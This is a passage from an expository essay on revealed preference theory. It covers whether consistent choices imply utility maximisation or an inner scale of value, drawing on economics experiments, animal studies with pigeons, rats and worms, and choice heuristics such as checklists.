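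One reply is that a fit can be more or less useful. An ordinary ranking summarises behaviour, as when a list of ten foods in order is enough to reproduce the pigeon's choices from all 45 pairs. Shah's function needs a separate entry for each thing the agent does, so it saves no effort over writing down the behaviour. The *Comment* similarly argues that if modelling something as a maximiser is a good idea, its behaviour will at least seem goal-directed to the modeller. For the robot, "it twitches" is a simpler description than a utility function. This seems right, but accepting it means conceding Shah's main point, because the evidence is then how well the description works rather than the fact that one exists.

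### When are two options the same?

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest takes nothing from a basket with one apple in it, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Her choices violate WARP, like those of the voter who always picks the central candidate. Anyone who knows about table manners can see that she would like an apple but doesn't want to take the last one. An observer who knew only what she took from each basket couldn't distinguish her from someone who was confused.

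Broome accepts that some redescriptions are legitimate and proposes two ways to limit them. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other allows any distinction, but requires the agent to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them justifies a preference. Suppose fear of looking like a coward doesn't give Maurice a reason to care how he came to be at home. Then the first proposal treats his two ways of staying at home as the same outcome, and the second requires him to be indifferent between them. Either way, he can't rank one at the top and the other at the bottom, so his preferences are inconsistent after all. The guest's preferences would presumably still count as consistent, because manners give her a reason to distinguish between her outcomes.

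Both proposals make transitivity a real constraint again, but whoever applies them has to judge which reasons are good. The philosopher James Dreier relies instead on what Maurice himself cares about. Maurice's preferences are fine if he cares about how staying at home compares with the particular alternative he turned down, but not if he hadn't noticed the circle or doesn't care about the comparison. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering. No experimenter can offer him that choice, because if he turned down mountaineering he would be at home instead of mountaineering. Mamou objects that the test can also give the wrong answer. Someone else might have the same circle of preferences because she feels homesick in Rome whenever she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's, but she may well prefer mountaineering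 to home-instead-of-Rome, and so fail the test. Mamou thinks decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and can't be used to judge whether that description is right.

An experimenter can't ask pigeons about their reasons, but she can decide beforehand that an outcome is, say, a type and quantity of food, and refuse to divide it further. A pigeon whose choices go in a circle then fails the test, and so does the woman with the apple. This method assumes that the agent cares about nothing else, so a pigeon that fails may have inconsistent preferences, or it may care about something the experimenter left out. Some of Shah's critics similarly suggested considering only utility functions over states of the world, which would exclude the function that fits any behaviour. But this also excludes some ordinary preferences. A chess player who wants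 to win without cheating cares how the final position came about, and no function of final positions can represent that. Shah replied that we would first need a reason to think that an AI system cares only about states of the world, and that the argument would then depend on that reason, whatever it was.

### Passing by luck

Fixing the options isn't enough if the test is too easy. Suppose a pigeon chooses between every pair of n foods by flipping a coin. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) equally likely patterns of choice, and n! of them match a ranking. The chance that its choices will be transitive is therefore

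n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2).

With three foods, 6 of the 8 possible patterns of pairwise choice are transitive, or 75%. The share falls to about 12% with five foods and about one in ten million with ten. Finding that a pigeon chooses transitively is therefore remarkable with ten foods but hardly worth reporting with three.

The formula also shows that people's answers about holiday packages were much more consistent than random answers would be. Only 15% of people were fully transitive, but someone who flipped a coin for every question would have had about one chance in 190,000 of being fully transitive. The median respondent was inconsistent about roughly 6 trios of packages, while a coin-flipper would be inconsistent about 21 on average.

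Flipping a coin is only one way to choose without regard to what is on offer. Suppose a pigeon always walks to the dish on its left, and the experimenter always puts peas to the left of maize and both to the left of wheat. The pigeon's choices will be transitive, and they would still be transitive with a hundred foods kept in a fixed order.

### Becker's random shopper

Even random purchases can show a good deal of order. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that a shopper who picks at random from the bundles that use up her budget will, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) uses onions to explain why. When they get more expensive, the same money buys fewer of them, so a random basket of groceries will contain fewer onions on average.

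*A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) proves a more general version in a few lines. Suppose a shopper with income I spends a random share α of it on oranges, at price p. She buys αI/p oranges, which averages ᾱI/p, where ᾱ is the mean of α. This average falls as p rises, however α is distributed. For example, if her budget is 8 and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, she spends an average of 4 on each good. When oranges cost 2 and apples cost 1, she buys an average of 2 oranges and 4 apples. When the prices swap, she averages 4 oranges and 2 apples. These are the same purchases that fitted the earlier utility function, the number of oranges multiplied by the number of apples. Without trying to, she makes purchases that on average maximise this function at any prices.

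Becker's paper can support opposite conclusions. *Of Microfoundations* reads Becker as defending standard economics against critics who found its psychology unrealistic, by arguing that markets would behave in much the same way even if the critics were right. But the same result makes downward-sloping demand poor evidence that anyone is maximising utility. *Of Microfoundations* adds that the result also makes it hard to infer from market prices and quantities how well off people think they are. According to *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, economists have used the random shopper both to assess rational choice theory and to defend it on the grounds that people behave as if they maximised utility.

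### How often would a random shopper fail?

*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) uses Becker's shopper to measure a test's power, its ability to detect choices that don't come from maximising utility. It measures power as the probability that purchases picked at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely, would violate GARP.

In the oranges and apples example, the shopper's purchases violate GARP only if she could have afforded each bundle when she bought the other. This requires her to spend at least two thirds of her money on oranges when they are expensive and at most one third when they are cheap. For a random shopper, each has a probability of 1/3, so she fails one time in nine. We would therefore learn very little from seeing a real shopper pass. A test has no power at all if the shopper's income rises every year while prices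 stay the same, because she could never have afforded this year's bundle last year and so can't violate GARP whatever she buys.

*The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) applies Bronars's measure to two experiments. In the first, people divided money between themselves and a partner at various rates of exchange. Random choices would have violated GARP 75% of the time, but only 9% of participants violated it. In the second, people traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. This experiment used more budgets, so random choices would have violated GARP 91% of the time, compared with 44% of participants. In both cases people were far more consistent than chance. However, forgiving small violations also makes the test easier for random choosers to pass. If the pass mark is an efficiency index of 0.9, more than half of them pass in the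 first experiment.

A test can also look powerful on Bronars's measure and still miss the people it is meant to detect. Suppose a shopper randomly chooses what share of her money to spend on oranges, but always between 40% and 60%. She would never violate GARP with the two budgets above, because only more extreme shares produce a contradiction. Andreoni and colleagues therefore suggest building imaginary participants from real choices, taking one person's choice from one budget and another person's from the next. If these composites often violate GARP and the real participants rarely do, then the real participants' choices are more consistent than a mix of different people's choices.

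Most tests of GARP start from the assumption that a shopper maximises utility, and reject it only if her purchases contradict it. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational*, instead start from the assumption that she chooses randomly. They conclude that she approximately maximises utility only if her purchases are too orderly for random choice to be plausible. Passing a test that random choices would usually pass is therefore not counted as evidence that she maximises utility.

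### Noisy choices

Animals rarely make the same choice every time, so biologists have often looked at which option an animal takes most of the time. Bateson et al. (2002) list earlier experiments in which grey jays and honeybees appeared to violate transitivity by this measure. The jays all preferred one raisin 28 cm inside a tube to two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred the one raisin to the three.

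Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, think researchers have been too quick to draw conclusions from such patterns. An animal's majority choices can go in a circle even when it has a consistent ranking each day, as with the pigeon that had three rankings. They can also fit a ranking when the animal doesn't have a consistent one each day. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine an academic choosing where to meet a student. He takes the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These majority choices fit a ranking, but he can't be following a ranking each day. If he were, he would rank the alumni centre above the library and the library above the coffee shop on at least 80% of days, so he would take the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least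 80% of the time, not 70%.

Counting the circles in someone's choices can also mislead. Regenwetter and colleagues describe someone who chooses between shapes numbered from 0 to 101 and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. That exception creates one circle if 0 beats 2, but a hundred if 0 beats 101.

A reanalysis of data from more than 20 studies of people and animals, many of them designed to produce intransitive choices, found no more violations of transitivity than would be expected from statistical error. It counted choices as transitive if they fit any mixture of rankings, as in a random utility model. This is a good reason to doubt the claims of intransitivity, but it is much weaker evidence that the people and animals had rankings. An animal that ignored the options and chose at random would take each option in a pair half the time, which fits an equal mixture of all possible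 rankings, however many options there are. With three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of choice proportions fit some mixture, though this share falls as options are added.

*(Ir)rationality of Animal Choice* (Regenwetter, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2021) warns biologists about two further mistakes. One is to pool the choices of many animals, which can produce circular preferences that no single animal has. The other is to reject a hypothesis that hardly anyone holds and treat this as support for a favourite theory. For instance, rejecting the hypothesis that animals choose at random supports every theory on which choices aren't random, including theories that contradict each other.

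### Predicting the next choice

A stricter test is to use some of the choices to find a ranking and see whether it predicts the others. Suppose an experimenter lists ten foods and offers a pigeon only neighbouring pairs, and it takes the higher food on the list each time. These nine choices fit a ranking, but any set of choices between those pairs would. The ranking also predicts what the pigeon will choose from each of the other 36 pairs. A coin-flipper would match all 36 predictions about once in 69 billion attempts. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) take a similar view of language models, treating new cases as the true test because it is so easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of preferences.

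Prediction also helps separate good redescriptions from empty ones. If the dinner guest dislikes taking the last of anything, she should leave the last pear as well as the last apple, and she should take the last apple when she is home alone. If Maurice is afraid of looking like a coward, he should be happy to stay home when nobody will find out he turned down the mountains. An observer who settles on the description first, and doesn't change it if the guest eats the last pear, risks being wrong. Similarly, the experimenter who suspects her pigeon just walks to the left can move the peas to the right-hand dish and see whether it follows them.

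## Does orderly choice require a scale of value inside the agent?

Suppose the pigeon passes every test so far. Its choices among ten foods fit a ranking, the ranking predicts what it takes from new pairs, and the pigeon follows the peas when the experimenter moves them to the right-hand dish. Many scientists would infer that something in its brain measures how good each food is. Spurrett sorts the arguments for such an inner scale of value, or "proximal currency", into three kinds. The first starts from order in behaviour, the second from the fact that an animal has only one body to act with, and the third from recordings of neurons. If either of the first two succeeds, we can learn that an agent has an inner scale without observing it.

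### Rats that trade sugar for stimulation

Rats will work frantically for pulses of electric current to the medial forebrain bundle, a tract in the brain, even if they miss their only meal of the day. Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, asked what such a crude signal could mean to a rat. Their answer relies on the claim that an animal can choose in an orderly way between goals that differ in many ways only if it represents the utility of all of them on a single dimension. They compare the animal to a shopper who finds potatoes at $2 a kilogram in one shop and 10 French francs in another. She can't tell which is the better deal until she converts one price into the other currency.

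In a 2013 blog post, *Shizgal and Conover's 'Orderly choice' argument and evidence*, Spurrett restates this as a valid argument with two premises. The experiments directly support the first, that orderly choice is possible. The dispute is over the second, that orderly choice requires a representation of value on one dimension.

Brain stimulation is an unusual reward because the rat obtains and consumes it with a single response and never gets full. Shizgal and Conover gave sugar the same two features. When a rat touched one spout, a tube delivered sugar solution straight into its mouth, and a drain then let the solution out of its stomach. When it touched the other spout, it got a train of electrical pulses. The sugar reward stayed the same, while the number of pulses varied from one two-minute trial to the next.

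The rat almost always chose sugar when the stimulation had few pulses, and chose stimulation when it had many. In between, at 34 or 38 pulses, it would work for the stimulation when there was no sugar, but chose sugar when both were available. So it can't have been following the rule "take the stimulation whenever it is above a certain strength". Shizgal and Conover infer that it compared the two rewards on a common measure and took the one with the higher value.

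They then offered a bundle on one spout, sugar together with a train of 43 pulses that the rat liked about as much as the sugar, and stimulation alone on the other. It had taken 48 pulses to draw the rat away from sugar, but it took 68 to draw it away from the bundle. The original report, *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation* (Conover and Shizgal, 1994), concludes that rats can combine the two values as well as compare them. If the values simply add, 68 pulses were worth roughly twice as much to this rat as 43. Shizgal and Conover point out that we can add things only on a scale that measures something they share. A pan balance could in principle weigh neutrons and electrons together, because both have mass, but a voltmeter can't combine them, because only electrons have a net charge.

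Researchers ran two more experiments on how the rat arrives at these values. In one, a rat would give up strong stimulation for salty water only when it was short of sodium. In the other, the experimenters closed the drain so that the sugar solution stayed in the stomach. Within half an hour, one rat had lost its preference for the bundle, and two others had come to prefer the stimulation alone. Neither the lack of sodium nor the sugar solution in the stomach had much effect on the value of the stimulation itself.

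Shizgal and Conover explain this with two stages. In the first, the brain keeps different tastes apart, so a shortage of salt can make salt more valuable without doing the same for sugar. In the second, it reduces each reward to a single quantity, and the electric current acts at this stage. If only the total amount of activity matters here, the current can be rewarding without imitating any natural pattern of firing. Earlier research had indeed found that firing many of the relevant neurons slowly could be just as rewarding as firing a few of them fast.

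These last results are better evidence for an inner scale than the trade-offs are, because they separate steps in the process that produces the choice. But they come from rats choosing between a few rewards, whereas Shizgal and Conover's premise is about what any orderly chooser must have. Spurrett (2009), in *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?*, concludes that the strong form of the argument fails.

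### One body for many behaviours

An animal with food on its left and water on its right can't eat and drink at once. The physiologist Charles Sherrington noticed a similar conflict between reflexes, which often require the same muscles to do different things. As Spurrett explains, Sherrington thought that competing reflexes converge on a "final common path", where only one of them takes control of the muscles. In 1975 the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly extended the idea to whole behaviours, and Shizgal and Conover cite them to support their own claim about a single dimension. Spurrett argues more cautiously that such a bottleneck makes it more likely that a unified representation of value helps to determine what the body does.

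The caution is justified, because a bottleneck requires only that one activity win at a time. Suppose that in some animal feeding shuts off drinking, drinking shuts off resting, and resting shuts off feeding. When two of these compete, one always wins and the muscles never receive contradictory signals, but the animal's choices go in a circle. If instead each system sends a signal and the strongest wins, the animal's behaviour at any moment will fit a ranking, and the signals will form a single scale of strength. Whether that scale also measures how good each activity would be depends on what makes the signals strong or weak.

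Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Spurrett*, points out that no programmer has put counters in the brain to keep track of utility. He suggests that we might have to take the word "currency" almost literally. Perhaps neurons compete for something they can use, such as the means to grow more connections, and become more influential as a result. This competition could determine what an animal does without anything keeping track of utility for the animal.

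### Choosing by checklist

Bottlenecks leave open whether an agent could choose in a fully orderly way without a scale of value. *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) describes a procedure that seems to allow this. A man at a used-car lot states his maximum price, then asks for a manual transmission, then a sports car, then an Italian one, and eventually drives away in a red Alfa Romeo.

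In general, the chooser works through a list of properties in a fixed order. At each step, he discards the remaining options that lack the property, unless they all lack it. He can insist on a property by counting "buy nothing" as an option that has it. Then, if no car on the lot has the property, he buys nothing.

Suppose a buyer's list has three properties: the car costs less than $30,000, it is a manual, and it is red. Let a equal 1 if a car has the first property and 0 if it doesn't, and define b and c the same way for the second and third. These three properties give eight kinds of car.

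| Cheap (a) | Manual (b) | Red (c) | 4a + 2b + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the lot has a cheap red automatic, a cheap blue automatic and an expensive red manual, the buyer discards the expensive car, finds that neither of the others is a manual, and takes the red one. Its utility in the table is 5, against 4 and 3 for the others. The function u = 4a + 2b + c matches his choice from every possible lot because each weight is greater than the sum of the weights after it. A cheap car therefore beats an expensive one even if the expensive one is both manual and red. But the buyer never does any arithmetic or gives a car a number, and the function 9a + 3b + c would describe his choices equally well.

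Mandler and colleagues prove that anyone who uses a checklist, however long, chooses as if maximising a preference relation. Each option's answers form a row of yeses and noes. If two options' answers differ, the option with a yes at the first difference ranks higher. This works like alphabetical order, so any two options are comparable and the ranking is transitive.

A chooser who follows the checklist always selects the top option in this ranking. At any step, the remaining options match on every property checked so far, since otherwise the chooser would have discarded some of them. The chooser would discard the top option only if it lacked a property that another remaining option had, but then that other option would rank above it. The chooser discards every lower-ranked option by the time they check the first property on which it differs from the top one.

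Each extra question doubles the number of options a checklist can tell apart, so 20 questions are enough for 1,048,576 options. Mandler and colleagues also prove a converse, that a checklist of k properties can produce any ranking with n levels, where k is the smallest whole number for which 2^k is at least n. For options numbered from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), the three properties could be, in order, membership in the groups {5, 6, 7, 8}, {3, 4, 7, 8}, and {2, 4, 6, 8}.

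However, this converse is less help against Shizgal and Conover than it seems. Options 3, 4, 7 and 8 may have nothing in common except their places in the ranking, in which case the agent can't check the second property without already knowing roughly how good each option is. Another of the paper's constructions uses properties of the form "at least as good as x", and an agent checking these is consulting values at every step. The checklist is a real counterexample only if the agent can recognise the properties without consulting values, as a car buyer can recognise price and colour.

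The rats' choices also fit a checklist of properties, in this order: a train of at least 68 pulses, the bundle of sugar and stimulation, a train of at least 48 pulses, sugar alone, and any train at all. A rat that followed this list would choose sugar over a train of 38 pulses, but would work for that train when sugar wasn't available. It would also need 20 more pulses to give up the bundle than to give up sugar alone. Shizgal and Conover ruled out a single threshold, but not a set of thresholds that depend on the alternative.

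Their own explanation, a common scale of value, is still better than the list. The real rat shifted its choices gradually over a range of strengths, but the list has only sharp cut-offs. The list would also need another entry for each new reward and a different order whenever the rat ran short of salt, while a common scale can cover all these cases. The experiments therefore support an inner scale as the best explanation of what these rats did, but they don't show that orderly choice requires one.

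It can be hard to tell from decisions alone whether people are using a procedure like this. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, describe a study of London magistrates deciding whether to grant unconditional bail. A simple decision tree, which uses one fact at a time and can stop after any of them, typically predicted between 85% and 92% of decisions that had not been used to build it. The magistrates said instead that they considered many factors, as the law requires, including the seriousness of the crime and whether the defendant had a home. They may have been using the simple rule without knowing it. But a rule that used every factor also predicted their decisions well, and Hutchinson and Gigerenzer conclude that the outcomes alone don't show which information the magistrates considered or how they processed it.

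### Taking the first option that will do

The employer who interviews candidates alphabetically and hires the first who is good enough is "satisficing", a term from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. A utility function also fits her choices. It assigns the candidate at position i in the alphabetical order a utility of 1/i if that candidate is acceptable and −1/i if not. This gives the same ranking that fitted her choices earlier, with the acceptable candidates in alphabetical order and then the rest in reverse.

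She does judge the candidates, but only as good enough or not. All the finer distinctions in the utility function come from alphabetical order.

Now suppose the order of interviews changes. If Adams and Young are both acceptable, she hires whichever she meets first, so she can make different choices from the same pair. With a third acceptable candidate, Moore, she could hire Adams over Moore, Moore over Young and Young over Adams. Her standards are the same in every case. Her earlier choices were consistent because she interviewed candidates in alphabetical order, and an observer who didn't know this could easily have attributed the consistency to a scale of value.

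Checklists can fail in a similar way. Mandler and colleagues describe a shopper whose checklist for cameras begins with being on the top shelf, then being in a price range, then having a black finish. He may choose different cameras from two shops with the same stock because they arrange their shelves differently. Counting the same camera on two shelves as two options would restore his consistency, but we would then need to know each shop's layout to predict what he would buy.

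The theorem also depends on the chooser judging each option on its own. Suppose a shopper first rejects any camera that costs over $10 more than another one available, then takes the best of what remains. Camera A costs $100, B costs $108 and C costs $116, and the more expensive ones are better. She picks B over A and C over B, because each pair differs by only $8, but she picks A over C because C costs $16 more. Whether a camera passes her price test depends on which other cameras are available. Mandler and colleagues note that an agent who eliminates options through such comparisons may behave very differently from a utility maximiser.

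### Tables and overrides

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a conversation of limited length by looking up a stored reply for whatever had been said so far. He thought all the intelligence in its replies belonged to its programmers, not to the machine. An agent could choose in the same way, using a table that pairs every menu with one of its options. If the person who wrote the table followed a ranking, the agent's choices will fit that ranking perfectly. The ranking explains the choices, but it was in that person's mind and need not be anywhere in the agent.

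The table would have to be enormous. Twenty options make 1,048,555 menus of two or more, and a million options make about 500 billion pairs alone. We can therefore rule out a table for an animal that chooses consistently among a great many unfamiliar options. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a checklist, because 20 yes-or-no properties are enough to distinguish a million options.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks showed another way to do without values. Spurrett describes Brooks's "subsumption architecture", in which layers of control link sensors fairly directly to movements and one layer can override another. For example, a cleaning robot might back away from stairs whenever it detects them, otherwise go to its charger if its battery is low, and otherwise sweep. Its behaviour fits a ranking of safety above charging and charging above sweeping, but no part of it compares the three. The hormone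 that stops a sea slug from feeding while it lays eggs works in much the same way.

Brooks argued that robots have little need for internal representations, because the world is its own best representation. People can sometimes do tasks without them too. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer explain that a player running to catch a high ball can adjust his speed so that the ball's angle above the horizon stays constant. He will then meet the ball when it comes down, without working out where it will land.

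Spurrett replies that even if an agent can look at the world instead of consulting a map, it can't find values that way. An animal can see where a waterhole is, but it can't tell by looking whether a drink is worth the risk of meeting a lion, because that depends partly on how thirsty the animal is. This is a good answer to the claim that no agent needs to represent values, but the cleaning robot still behaves in an orderly way without representing them. A fixed override can't explain why Shizgal and Conover's rats chose sugar over a short train of pulses but a long train over sugar.

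### Does a checklist represent value after all?

A defender of the inner scale might say that the car buyer has one. At every step, each remaining car is higher in his own ranking than every car he has discarded. His answers also give the utilities. A cheap red automatic gets yes, no, yes, which we can write as the binary number 101. That equals 5, the same value that 4a + 2b + c gives.

The set of surviving cars appears to meet Spurrett's definition of a proximal currency. It carries information about value because it separates better cars from worse ones, and the procedure uses that information by considering only the cars in the set at its next step. Spurrett also requires representation only in a weak sense. In *The Descent of Preferences*, he accepts "tracking" in place of "representation", provided that something does the job.

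But if we read the definition this generously, it is hard to find an orderly agent that doesn't satisfy it. An entry in a lookup table such as "from peas and maize, take peas" carries the information that peas are at least as good as maize, and the agent uses it to choose. The problem is worse for a subjective ultimate currency, which ranks options by the agent's choices, because anything that reliably determines those choices will carry information about the ranking.

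Spurrett does require the states to be structured and integrated. This seems to exclude the table, because someone could change the entry for peas and maize without changing the others. The requirement doesn't clearly exclude the checklist. If the buyer moved "red" to the top of his list, his choices would change together and still fit a single ranking.

A stricter criterion would require the agent to have, for each option, a separate state that registers how good the option is overall, whatever makes it good. Spurrett's account of preferences points in this direction. He says that preferences have to be in terms of a quantity more abstract than any of the things the animal trades off, because an animal is sometimes short of calories, sometimes of water and sometimes of time. We could test for such a quantity by checking whether very different options can put the agent in the same state because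 they are equally good, as sugar and 43 pulses may have done for the rat.

The car buyer fails this test. Halfway through his list, he knows that the remaining cars are cheap, but his procedure would work just as well if he didn't know that cheapness was good. Price takes priority over colour only because he asks about it first, and no step records how much either matters.

If we read "represented" loosely, Shizgal and Conover are right that orderly choice requires an inner scale, but only because nearly any mechanism that produces orderly choice counts as one. If we read it strictly, their premise is a substantive claim about how agents work, but the checklist is a counterexample.

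### A good design, though not the only one

Spurrett defends a weaker claim, that representing values is a good way to choose efficiently, so evolution will often favour it. By efficiency he means getting more of what serves the animal's goals while giving up less to get it. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* he adds that nobody expects evolution to produce animals that seek knowledge for its own sake. Information about the world is no use to an animal that can't set priorities among its possible actions.

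Setting priorities well is difficult because an animal's actions can bring it food, water, rest or a mate, but can also use up energy and time and put it in danger. The animal also has to work out what it needs from ambiguous signals. Sweeteners with no calories set off receptors that serve to detect digestible sugar, and the response of salt receptors depends on how much sodium is already in the body. Even temperature is hard to judge, because its receptors are unevenly distributed. People have about eight cold receptors for every warm one on the nose, about four on the cheeks, and almost no cold receptors on the lips. The body has to combine these uneven readings before it can tell whether to look for warmth.

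An animal with fixed priorities will miss opportunities, as Spurrett (2018) points out in *Affording Affordances*. Suppose an animal always puts water before food. It will choose a place with 11 units of water and no food over one with 10 units of water and plenty of food. An animal that can weigh a little water against a lot of food will usually do better.

Spurrett's claim depends on four conditions. The parts of the body must have more than one use. A car's airbag has only one, so there is nothing to weigh it against. The animal's situation must also be hard to interpret, because if a simple cue always indicated the best action, the animal could just respond to it. Finally, the benefits must outweigh the resources needed to build and run the system, and the design must be able to evolve from what the species already has.

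How much an agent loses by ignoring trade-offs also depends on its environment. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer discuss Take The Best, a procedure that compares two things one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first cue that distinguishes them. If each cue has more weight than all the lesser ones combined, like the weights of 4, 2 and 1 for the cars, Take The Best gives the same answers as adding up all the weighted cues. They report that many of 20 real-world data sets come close to this pattern.

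One of these tasks was to judge which of two German cities was larger from nine cues, such as whether the city had a university. Take The Best was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, multiple regression, which weights and adds all the cues. This was a judgement of fact, not a choice between goods, so an animal's trade-offs between food and safety could follow a different pattern. But the result means we can't assume a procedure will perform badly just because it ignores most of the information.

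The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that most animals need preferences. As Spurrett reports his view, an animal's surroundings are full of deception, such as cuckoo eggs that look like a reed warbler's own, but the parts of its body all benefit from its success. Its internal signals of hunger or thirst will therefore be reliable, and a fixed hierarchy of drives will usually be enough to decide what it does next.

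Spurrett thinks this is too optimistic. An animal's genes don't all have exactly the same interests, and other organisms living in its body might benefit from manipulating it. Even honest signals can be hard to combine, since an animal's needs change at different speeds and affect one another. He accepts that many animals switch between modes, such as foraging and defending territory, but argues that values could still guide choices within a mode, as when herring gulls prefer to sit on eggs of certain sizes, shapes and colours. Values could also help determine when an animal changes modes. Very hungry animals take risks while foraging that well-fed ones avoid, which we wouldn't expect if safety always came first.

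Sterelny and Spurrett may disagree less than they seem to. Sterelny was mainly interested in states resembling human desires, which represent goals, while Spurrett's preferences only have to represent how good an action would be. Spurrett thinks a drive does roughly what he wants a preference to do if it registers how strong a need is and affects behaviour accordingly. The rest of the dispute is largely empirical. Spurrett gives reasons to think a rigid hierarchy would be a disadvantage, but how much of a disadvantage depends on how a species lives.

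Spurrett also argues from learning. An animal that learns from rewards changes its behaviour according to how good the results were, so it needs some signal of that. He treats this kind of learning as diagnostic of preferences, and cites evidence of it in bees, crabs and cephalopods, among others. This is a better inference than the one from orderly choice, because a fixed checklist or override doesn't learn. But it may still not establish a full scale of value, because an animal could repeat what it was doing just before a reward, and repeat it more after a larger reward, without estimating beforehand how good each option would be.

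Even where evolution favours preferences, Spurrett expects them to be incomplete, because representing values takes time and resources. An animal might first choose between foraging and resting, and only then between particular places to forage, so it never compares a particular place with resting. Some behaviours, such as a newborn's first attempts to feed, may be so important that it is better to produce them automatically. Different parts of the brain may keep their own rough versions of the animal's preferences, because using a central record would be slow. These versions can conflict, which might be why an addict who has given up a drug still turns to look at things associated with it. The result would be a patchwork of local comparisons, which is close to the view of Walasek and Brown, who think that people compare options using different values in different situations.

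### Inconsistent agents that do have a scale

A complete scale of value doesn't guarantee orderly choices either, even if the agent uses it whenever it chooses. Suppose we change only the final step of the chess program that scores every position, so that it plays the second-best move it can find, to give a child a chance of winning. It still has a single scale and uses it for every decision. But if the best of three moves were unavailable, it would switch from the second-best to the third-best, even though the second-best was still available, which violates WARP.

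Randomness can have a similar effect. Suppose a pigeon's brain assigns 3 to peas, 2 to maize and 1 to wheat, and the pigeon chooses each food with a probability proportional to its value. If it is offered each pair once a day, it will take peas over maize 3/5 of the time, maize over wheat 2/3 of the time, and wheat over peas 1/4 of the time. The chance that it does all three on the same day is 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 10%, and the chance of a circle in the opposite direction is also 10%, so its choices go in a circle on one day in five. A pigeon that flipped a coin would do so on one day in four, so anyone who watched for only a few days would have trouble telling the two apart. Over a longer period, the first pigeon's majority choices would reveal its ranking.

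The way a brain stores values can also make choices inconsistent. Cells in the retina respond to how bright something is relative to the recent average, which lets them convey a wide range of brightness with a limited signal. Spurrett cites evidence that brains encode value in a similar way. Suppose, for example, that an animal represents each option's value as a share of the total. Two options worth 6 and 4 get 0.6 and 0.4, a difference of 0.2. If we add a third option worth 2, the first two get 0.5 and 0.33, a difference of only 0.17. With the same amount of noise in its brain, the animal will confuse the first two options more often, even though their values haven't changed.

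Spurrett suggests that a similar compression of delays could explain why animals discount hyperbolically. An animal may barely register the difference between waiting ten days and waiting twelve, but clearly register the difference between no wait and two days. It could then prefer the larger, later of two rewards when both are far off, and switch to the smaller, sooner one as they get closer. The animal's inner scale of value would itself produce this switch, so the switch would not prove that the animal lacks such a scale.

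## What has been found inside animals that choose consistently?

An animal's choices alone don't show whether it has an inner scale of value, so researchers have to study its nervous system. Most of this work has been on monkeys and people, but a worm has the simplest nervous system anyone has studied this way.

### A worm between two foods

Katzen and colleagues applied GARP to *C. elegans*, a microscopic, bacteria-eating roundworm with 302 neurons. They offered the worms two species of bacteria, a better food on which worms grow quickly and a poorer one on which they grow a little more slowly. A vacuum clamp held each worm at the border between two flowing streams, one of each food, and left its head free to swing between them. The worm swallows by contracting its throat, so the researchers used electrodes to count these contractions, or "pumps", in each stream over 12 minutes.

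Pumps served as money. One pump brings in twice as many bacteria if the stream is twice as dense, so doubling a food's density halves its price in pumps. A pump spent in one stream can't be spent in the other. Varying the two densities created seven budgets.

Katzen and colleagues found no violations of GARP, a perfect score of 1 on the efficiency index, either in worms that had spent the previous day with both foods or in worms that were new to them. But with only seven budgets, random choices would have passed the test 87% of the time. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict what they would do with 11 budgets from experiments on people, a test that random choices pass only 6% of the time. No worm faced these 11 budgets, but the predicted choices contained no violations and still passed at least 98% of the time after the researchers added realistic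 noise.

No single worm faced all seven of the original budgets. The researchers tested each worm on only one pair of food densities, so that it wouldn't fill up and change its preferences, and averaged the results across worms. Like Becker's random shoppers, worms that fed at random would, on average, spend half their pumps in each stream whatever the densities, and those averages would fit a utility function perfectly. The better evidence that the worms weren't feeding at random is that they responded to both food quality and density. At equal densities they spent more than half their pumps on the better food, and training increased that share. When the better food was dilute enough, they spent most of their pumps on the poorer one.

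The averages closely fit a utility function that economists often use for human shoppers. If h and m are the amounts of better and poorer food a worm eats, it is

U = (βh^ρ + (1 − β)m^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here β determines how much the better food counts, and ρ determines how easily one food substitutes for the other. When ρ is 1, one food makes up for the other at a constant rate, so a maximiser would eat only whichever was the better buy. As ρ approaches 0, with β at one half, the function approaches ranking bundles by the product of the two amounts, like the function that fitted the purchases of oranges and apples. Training raised both β and ρ.

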